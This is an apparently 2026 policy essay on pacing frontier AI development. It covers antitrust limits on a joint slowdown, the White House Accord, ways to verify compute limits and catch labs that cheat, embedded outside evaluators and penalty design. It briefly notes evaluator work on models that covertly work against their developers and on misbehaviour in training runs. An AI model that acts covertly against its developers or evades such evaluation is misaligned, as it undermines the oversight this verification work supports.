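Other lab leaders quickly endorsed the essay, but they did not all support the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave labs free to race with hidden internal models, where pacing is hardest to sustain. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*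 reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The only specific promise that followed was to admit evaluators, which a lab can do without any agreement.

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. In November, Amodei turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in June his company had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did so. The two statements are compatible if he means a lasting stop, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the June offer would want to know whether he does.

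### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff has to show that there was an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to pause has not made one, and courts do not infer one merely because a rival later pauses too.

If there was an agreement, the court asks what kind. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But it condemns a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. One is an agreement among competitors to restrict output, because buyers then get less and usually pay more. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop and release products, so it looks like a restriction of output. Holland & Knight's description of that category includes limits on the pace of production, and the firm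 thinks no safety argument is likely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict it.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' professional society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. As Felstead recounts, the Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own industry.

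A lab's lawyers could still dispute that a slowdown restricts output. In Larsen and Dean's example of a research cap, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan similarly distinguishes standards for pacing research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. His model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain.

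The legal risk depends on how labs make the promise. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the first three, along with a legal duty to stop.

| Version | What holds a lab to the pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little, because each lab decides for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other labs | High, with a danger of per se condemnation |
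| Shared auditor | A separate contract between each lab and one auditor, whose findings trigger the pause | More defensible, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's product |
| Legal duty | A statute | Largely disappears |

Alaga and Schuett are more hopeful than Felstead about third parties, which they call an elegant way around some of the antitrust concerns. Felstead's caution seems justified, since labs that sign matching contracts with the same auditor know what the others have signed. Felstead is more open than Holland & Knight to the idea that a court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. But he doubts that this would reassure a lab's general counsel, who has to consider years of litigation, class actions and damages of three times the loss.

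Felstead also observes that the features that might make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) would prove that an agreement existed. An illegal agreement is also a poor commitment because courts generally refuse to enforce it, so a lab that had stopped could not sue a partner that had secretly continued.

Labs can still do a lot without an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models have no contract, and each stops because it sees the other stop. Each lab could independently publish the conditions under which it would stop and let outsiders confirm whether it had. That could be enough for labs that trust each other a lot. Labs with less trust may be willing to stop together but not to go first. They would need to settle on a common date, and that conversation would be evidence of an agreement.

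### What would make it lawful

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures in research or production. A venture that notifies the authorities can be held liable only for the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. Several labs could therefore set up a joint safety laboratory with fairly modest legal risk. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a joint pause would, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's confidential information.

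The Act also covers bodies that develop technical standards through open and balanced procedures. It protects the standards body but not the participating companies, so it would be of limited use to a few labs meeting in private. Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection "only partial". The firm contrasts a collective promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise much more favorably, but that promise would not limit how fast any lab moves.

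Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. With guidance, labs would know what federal officials are likely to challenge, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

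Amodei suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver would help only if it came from someone with the power to grant it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of price fixing argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity. Labs that slowed down together because a president had encouraged them would therefore still risk antitrust liability.

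Congress could remove the antitrust risk by allowing labs to agree or by ordering them to stop. Felstead reasons that a lab obeying an order to stop at specified capability levels would plainly not be conspiring. An exemption would leave the choice to the labs but let them write contracts that courts could enforce. Each lab could, for example, deposit money that it would lose if an auditor found a breach. Felstead warns against a general exemption because labs could use it to hide ordinary collusion. A narrow exemption could allow agreements to limit research compute but not agreements on prices or customers.

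Antitrust risk also affects what directors can approve. Courts usually defer to directors who make informed decisions in good faith, and a board could reasonably conclude that a joint slowdown protects the company from a disaster that would destroy it. A joint slowdown is easier to defend to shareholders than a unilateral pause. But directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even to protect it, so a board can hardly approve an agreement that its lawyers call illegal per se.

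### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint promise so far does not limit speed, and so avoids the problem. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

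The one-page text commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which results should stop a training run |
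| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | How much power the team has |
| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Who the auditor is, what method it uses and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports | What the directors must do if a problem remains |

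The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually provide a stricter measure. For now, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, there is no common auditor or testing method.

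Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies don't have to publish their audits, so the public can disapprove of a breach only if someone discovers it.

Gan uses his model of three racing labs to estimate what such an accord could achieve if it led to far more safety work. He raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, much more than the Accord requires, and lets the labs choose their own share for capability research. They raise that share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance falls to 4.1 percent. By his formulas, it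 would have been about 46 percent if the labs had kept research at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

These figures describe a calibrated scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The labs put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into research, leaving none for customers, only because the model omits revenue from customers along the way. A lab like Anthropic, which has to pay for its chips, could not speed up that much. The 4.1 percent is also an extreme case, because it allows the common rule to delay progress for as long as the labs jointly prefer. At the usual safety share, a common rule limited to one year of delay removed much less of the risk. The comparison still shows that even a large increase in safety work leaves each lab with a reason to go faster.

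Supporters of the Accord can reply that it is a beginning. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and he called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Any later limit on speed will need people inside each lab who know what its models can do, outsiders with access, and directors who receive their reports. The Accord asks companies to put all of these in place before any limit is set. It also says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

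That case is reasonable if the next step does concern speed. A law that copied the four layers would make the audits compulsory but leave each lab as free to race as before. The regular meetings could also raise antitrust questions, a concern Gan attributes to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The companies face less legal risk while they discuss only safety controls. If they used the meetings to agree on a pace, they would face the problem that the Accord avoids.

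### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because the members often benefit at everyone else's expense. Critics make the same objection to pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He agrees that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* opposes the regulation as well, arguing that the burden would drive out new companies while established ones could afford it. Before the September essay, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to letting drug companies design the approval process for the generic drugs that compete with them.

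The cost of compliance is a concern, especially for small companies. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. For a company with $100 million in annual revenue, the same amount would be twice its revenue. A rule can spare small companies by applying only above a high threshold, as California's law does with some of its duties. A newcomer would then face the full cost only as it approached the frontier, though that is also when it would begin to threaten the leaders.

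A limit could protect the leading labs even if compliance cost nothing, because delaying every lab by the same amount preserves their head start. Gan's common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff, as a cartel would aim to do, although most of the gain here comes from avoiding a catastrophe. The labs' support for a limit therefore does not establish whether the public would benefit from it.

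The signatures on the July statement count somewhat against the cartel theory. Schulman of Thinking Machines and Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence both signed, even though a limit designed for incumbents would hurt their young companies. However, they asked only for tools and might object to a particular limit.

The form of the limit matters more than who first proposed it. If each lab may spend the same percentage of its compute on capability research, the lab with the most chips can still do the most research, whereas a limit set at the same amount of compute for every lab forces the largest to cut back and lets smaller labs catch up to the limit. An incumbent that mainly wanted to protect its lead would therefore favour the percentage. Its willingness to accept an equal amount set by a body it does not control would be better evidence of its motives than another published essay.

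## Checking that a limit is kept

A lab that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to know whether they have slowed down, and a government that threatens a penalty needs proof of a breach. Either way, someone has to find the chips and establish what they are being used for, and do both before a violator has gained much. The labs' own announcements are not enough. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its autumn halt three weeks after it had ended.

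Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that inspectors must control every place with enough computing power to break an agreement. (A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI runs on.) This gives inspectors three tasks:

- keep monitored facilities from breaking the rule
- bring every new chip into a monitored facility
- find existing chips that nobody has declared

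The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements. Together they include 15 kinds of measure for monitoring facilities, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden chips. Seven of the eight would put inspectors on site, but two have no method for finding hidden chips. One of those two is the worldwide ceiling of 10²⁵ operations proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap.

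Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to manage the first two tasks because, as a last resort, they can cut the power to a facility or halt chip production. Both measures are technically reliable, but a government will rarely use them to settle an ordinary doubt.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to find because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could count chips as they leave. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adding a global registry of chip sales and requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. These records would show who owns or rents a chip, but a cloud provider may still not know what a customer is training.

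Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Inspectors can find those by searching satellite images for unusual cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that small buildings rarely have. A smaller site looks like an ordinary building. The table also shows how long each cluster would need for a large training run, assuming an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

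| Hidden cluster | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | A load of about 100 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers on a small building | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 790 years |

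Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection by satellite becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100s. A cheat who is willing to wait longer can break a ceiling on training runs with fewer chips. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, which satellites should find. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁵ in the same time takes about 800, which they would probably miss. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, about 9,000 chips will do the work of those 80,000 in two years. Satellites can therefore support a high ceiling for perhaps two years, while a low one depends on chip records from the start.

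The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of satellite images, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses also draw steady power day and night.

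If inspectors track every new chip, they have to search for hidden older chips only once, when the agreement begins. A registry is therefore worth having before anyone agrees on a limit, because every month without one adds untracked chips that inspectors will have to search for later.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

A lab's own records are much more useful to an auditor who knows how many chips the lab has, because the auditor can compare the hours in the job log that Larsen and Dean propose with the total available. A lab with 500,000 chips has 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the auditor can ask about any that are not accounted for in the log.

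A lab could exceed its limit by secretly using chips it reports as idle. Larsen and Dean's example lab reports 7 percent of its compute as idle, which covers spares, downtime and new racks. If it used those chips for research, it would do almost 50 percent more research than their proposed 15 percent cap allows. Power meters could show whether the chips were really off.

The auditor also has to test whether a job was what the log claims. For a training run, the lab can save copies of the model along the way, and the auditor can pick a few stretches at random, repeat them with the declared code and data, and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and the auditor repeats *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

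1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the logged stretches of a training run are false, repeating 60 stretches chosen at random will find a false one about 95 percent of the time. If each stretch is a thousandth of the run, this uses 6 percent of the run's compute. Repeating stretches cannot detect jobs missing from the log, so the auditor still needs the count of chips. It also reveals the lab's code and data to whoever repeats the work. Cryptographic proofs of training could avoid that, but they are still at the research stage.

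#### Mechanisms in the chips

Chips could do part of the checking themselves. Proposals include capping their speed, limiting how fast they exchange data with other chips, and requiring a licence that each chip must renew regularly to keep running. Nvidia's H100 can already send a signed report of its identity and firmware, which lets a customer confirm that a rented machine is genuine, but the report does not show what the chip is computing.

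Most other ways of checking a limit are at an early stage. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all their mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that change the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first high-level design, and its author wants critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that works on such systems, describes research and pilots. Amodo would like labs to be able to prove, for example, that certain compute is running finished models and not training new ones.

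Even a perfect proof that a chip only runs a model would not rule out its use in training. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference, and Larsen and Dean count them as such, so the chip may be producing training data. The checker therefore has to track where the output goes. Millions of older chips also lack the security features that a built-in check would need. Sensors on their power and network cables might work instead, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as an open question whether they can in every case.

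### Evaluators inside the labs

People inside a lab can ask what a computing job was for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators since September 2026, on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. OpenAI announced an agreement with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access", including to source code, training data and monitoring systems.

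| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic may demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; early stage, with more limited access than METR |
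| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; interviews with pre-approved staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Samples of models and records from that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |
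| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

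The restriction on interviews affects the chance of catching a breach. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is.

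The evaluators' independence is a separate concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who may enter.

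Google and Meta took part in an earlier METR exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that they, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

None of the announced tasks is to check a limit on speed. The closest thing to such a check is a separate METR study of how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw data on training and compute and the results of unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace. Someone with inside access can evidently see whether a lab has slowed down. But the public has to take METR's word for it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of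 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions at the top.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that checking a limit doesn't have to wait for new chips or cryptography. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs. They could walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, but they could not change anything.

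Much of this information already exists, because labs log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs are capability research. They could also enforce rules that can't be written as a limit on operations, such as a limit on how long AI agents work alone or a ban on training for certain skills. To find hidden projects, inspectors would compare chip makers' sales records with the compute that labs declare.

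The argument is strong for large, declared projects. Hiding a major training run from people who can read the job scheduler and talk to the engineers would require many employees to lie. The argument is weaker on how inspectors would handle the volume of records. Choussat and Khoja suggest that they use AI agents to read the company's records, as the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did during six days at OpenAI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Inspectors with months on site would do better, but they would also have more to read.

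The proposal is also simple because it gives up secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that labs already leak so much through departing staff, spies and hackers that inspectors would add little to the leaks. The labs clearly disagree, since OpenAI won't show its internal messages even to assessors it chose itself. Low-tech checks may well be technically sufficient, but the labs have accepted only a small part of them. Working out terms on which rival states might accept them is harder still.

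### What each limit asks of a checker

A halt to training is the easiest limit to confirm. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and when it stops, the job disappears from the scheduler and the pattern of power use and network traffic changes. If doubt remains, the lab can switch the chips off and let an inspector watch the power meter. The inspector only has to establish whether the run has stopped, and the lab can prove that without explaining its methods.

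A limit on a share of compute takes more work to check. The auditor needs a complete inventory of chips, a log of every job, and a judgement about the purpose of each large one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people could verify now or in the near future. That seems right for the split between training and serving customers, but the split between capability and safety research is harder to verify because it depends on what the researchers intend and what they later do with the results. Still, an auditor can publish a verdict such as "below 15 percent" and keep the evidence private.

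A limit on the pace of progress is even harder to check. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But it estimated the new pace at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so it could not have told whether Anthropic was keeping to a limit of, say, twice the old pace. METR had unusually good access, and more documents might not have narrowed the range much, because both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence they had.

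Limits on risk are the hardest to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If experts with private data can only call a crossing "plausible", a ceiling of 1 percent risk a month will produce disputes that no inspection can settle. An inspector can usefully confirm that the lab used an agreed method and withheld nothing, but not that the risk is below the ceiling.

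### A monthly audit with errors

An example with invented figures shows what an imperfect audit can do. Six labs may each use 15 percent of their compute for capability research. Five of them use exactly that, and the sixth uses 21 percent. An auditor estimates every lab's share once a month, with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the estimate falls within 6 points of the truth about 95 percent of the time. The auditor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a line L. In any month,

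chance of a false alarm for an honest lab = 1 − Φ((L − 15)/3),

chance of missing the breach = Φ((L − 21)/3),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Alarm line | False alarms a year, five honest labs | Breach missed in one month | Breach missed three months in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 percent | 9.5 | 16 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 21 percent | 1.4 | 50 percent | 12.5 percent |
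| 24 percent | 0.08 | 84 percent | 60 percent |

With the line at 18, the auditor soon catches the cheat but accuses an honest lab almost every month. If one lab in twenty cheats, only 22 percent of these alarms are correct, so a regulator who fined a lab after a single alarm would usually be wrong. With the line at 24, honest labs are safe from false alarms, but the cheat will probably go undetected for a whole quarter.

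The solution is to have an alarm trigger a closer inspection instead of a penalty. Suppose inspectors then confirm 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly condemn 1 percent of honest labs. With the alarm line at 18, they would condemn an honest lab about once in ten years, and the cheating lab would have only a 1.4 percent chance of going three months without being caught. They would also carry out nine or ten unnecessary inspections a year.

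All of this assumes that each month's error is independent of the last. A lab that mislabels the same research project every month will probably fool the same auditor every month. If the error repeats every month, the chance of missing the breach for three months rises from 0.4 percent back to 16 percent. The closer inspection should therefore use different evidence, such as interviews and power records, rather than a second reading of the same log.

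Delay is another problem, since METR's study of Anthropic took twelve weeks from arrival to publication. In Gan's scenario, an inquiry of that length could begin when labs had made half of the gain in capability and report when they had made nearly all of it. A hidden lead can also cause rivals to abandon an agreed pace, so late in this period the checks would have to run continuously, and any suspect job would have to stop while inspectors investigated it.

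### What checking costs

Labs worry most about trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, but an auditor needs that information to check a compute limit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also defends the redactions in METR's report on safety grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that explaining what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but a lab could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its speed.

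One remedy is to give the full evidence to a smaller audience. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may satisfy OpenAI's directors, but a rival lab deciding whether to keep its own research slow would want the evidence to go to someone OpenAI does not control, such as a regulator or an auditor both labs accept.

Checking also creates security risks. Every inspector with access to code and unreleased models is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and a store of logs from several labs would be a valuable target. Limiting inspectors to read-only access on the lab's own devices reduces the danger, but it also leaves the lab in control of the equipment they rely on for all their evidence.

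The burden on smaller firms depends on how large a data centre must be before its owner has to accept inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspecting one site cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), inspecting the first group would cost about $0.3 to $1.3 billion a year, and inspecting the second would cost $10 to $30 billion. Most of the added sites would belong to companies and universities with no prospect of training a frontier model. One of the eight proposals would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Inspecting only sites with at least 10,000 chips, and relying on sales records for smaller ones, would spare nearly all of these owners at first, but the threshold will fall toward the size of their sites as algorithms improve.

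## Penalties and whether governments will apply them

After inspectors prove a breach, a government still has to punish it. To deter labs, the penalty has to outweigh what a lab gains from the breach, and labs have to expect the government to impose it. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because governments are most reluctant to use their largest penalties.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

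Suppose a breach is worth G to a lab, the penalty is F, and q is the probability that the lab ends up paying. A lab that treats the matter purely as business keeps to the limit if

q · F > G.

The economist Gary Becker made this comparison famous in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Since only the product of q and F matters, a government could apparently save on inspectors by raising the fine. A one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion fine deters a risk-neutral lab as much as a certain fine of $1 billion.

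But q, the chance that a lab is fined for a breach, depends on both the chance that someone proves the breach and the chance that the government then acts, and the second tends to fall as the fine rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would collect a $2 billion fine in 80 percent of proven cases, but an $80 billion fine, which might bankrupt the lab, in only 1 percent. A lab that is caught would then pay an average of $1.6 billion under the smaller fine and $0.8 billion under the larger one, so a harsher law can deter less.

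### Europe's maximum fine

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or 15 million euros if that is higher. Because the 3 percent limit is based on the previous year, it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's reported revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though both figures should be treated as unaudited. A fine imposed in 2026 could reach $138 million. Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives a rough yearly rate of $68 billion, and 3 percent of that would be about $2 billion.

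Whether $2 billion is enough depends on the gain from the breach, for which the table uses three estimates. The first is the $200 million a year that Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture to evaluate its models. The second is the $1.6 billion of sales that a six-week delay might postpone. The third is a one-month lead over two level rivals, which in Gan's calibration is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's value, or $41 billion at Anthropic's offer price.

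| What the breach gains | Value to the lab | Chance of paying at which $2 billion deters | Fine needed if the lab pays half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year without an outside evaluator | $0.2 billion | 10 percent | $0.4 billion |
| No six-week delay, counting only sales | $1.6 billion | 78 percent | $3.2 billion |
| A one-month lead in the race | $41 billion | None | $82 billion |

The maximum European fine can therefore make a lab do the testing and paperwork the Act requires. It could not enforce a compute ceiling on a lab that believes it is competing for control of the industry. A fine large enough to do that would have to exceed a year's revenue. The Act's fines would deter a start-up with a high valuation and few sales even less. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product, and a fine of 15 million euros is about 0.05 percent of that.

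### Taking the gain away

A regulator can also cancel the advantage. If a lab that is caught loses the gain and pays a fine as well, it comes out behind on average when

F > G · (1 − q)/q.

With q at 90 percent, the fine needed to offset the $41 billion gain falls from $46 billion to under $5 billion. Some fine is still necessary, because a lab that can lose only what it gained has nothing to lose by trying.

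Regulators have removed the gain from a violation before. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete the models it had built on users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion works less well on a frontier lab, because its researchers would remember the methods. The other remedies also leave the lab with some of its gain, and they differ in how much they hurt people outside it.

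| Remedy | What the lab loses | What it keeps | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring a release | Sales of the new model | The model, for its own research | Customers, slightly |
| Withdrawing a model on sale | Current revenue | The model and what it learned | Customers who depend on the model |
| Ordering deletion | The model itself | Methods and experience | Customers, if the model was on sale |
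| Cutting off all compute | Research and revenue | Methods and staff | All customers, suppliers and lenders |
| Freezing research compute | Time | Its business | Few people outside the lab |

Cutting off all of Anthropic's compute would cost it about $5.7 billion of revenue a month, so the loss would exceed the $2 billion fine in 11 days. A government would hesitate to do that to the lab's customers. Freezing research compute is easier to carry out, and it allows the penalty and the gain to be measured in the same unit, time. If inspectors catch three breaches in four, the freeze has to set a lab back more than 1.33 months to deter it from a breach that gains one month, and nobody has to estimate the dollar value of a lead. The method fails late in a period of rapid AI progress, when a month's lead may already be decisive and there is no time left to take away from the lab.

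### How quickly Europe acts

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require changes. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it. Withdrawal is a stronger threat than a fine. If Europe brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share), two months off the market would cost more than a $2 billion fine. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a lab trains in America and uses only for its own research.

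By early December the Commission had held these powers for four months, too little time for a contested fine. Its record under its other digital laws gives some idea of what to expect. It opened its first cases under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined Apple 500 million euros 13 months later. The fine was about 0.15 percent of Apple's turnover, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, 120 million euros against X, came almost two years after it opened the case. A case opened on the first day of Gan's 18-month climb might end after the climb was over, with a fine far below the maximum.

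The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026, moving them to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, but a lab deciding whether to prepare for a future European compute ceiling would still notice that companies that had waited were better off than those that had prepared early.

### The states and Washington

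The American states have laws in place, but the fines are very small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations, but lowered them to $1 million and $3 million to get the governor's signature. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

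SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise to pause in the framework becomes a legal duty. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would have required Anthropic to explain why it dropped its pledge to pause, but would not have stopped it from doing so. SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more than its fines, since they make someone more likely to report a breach.

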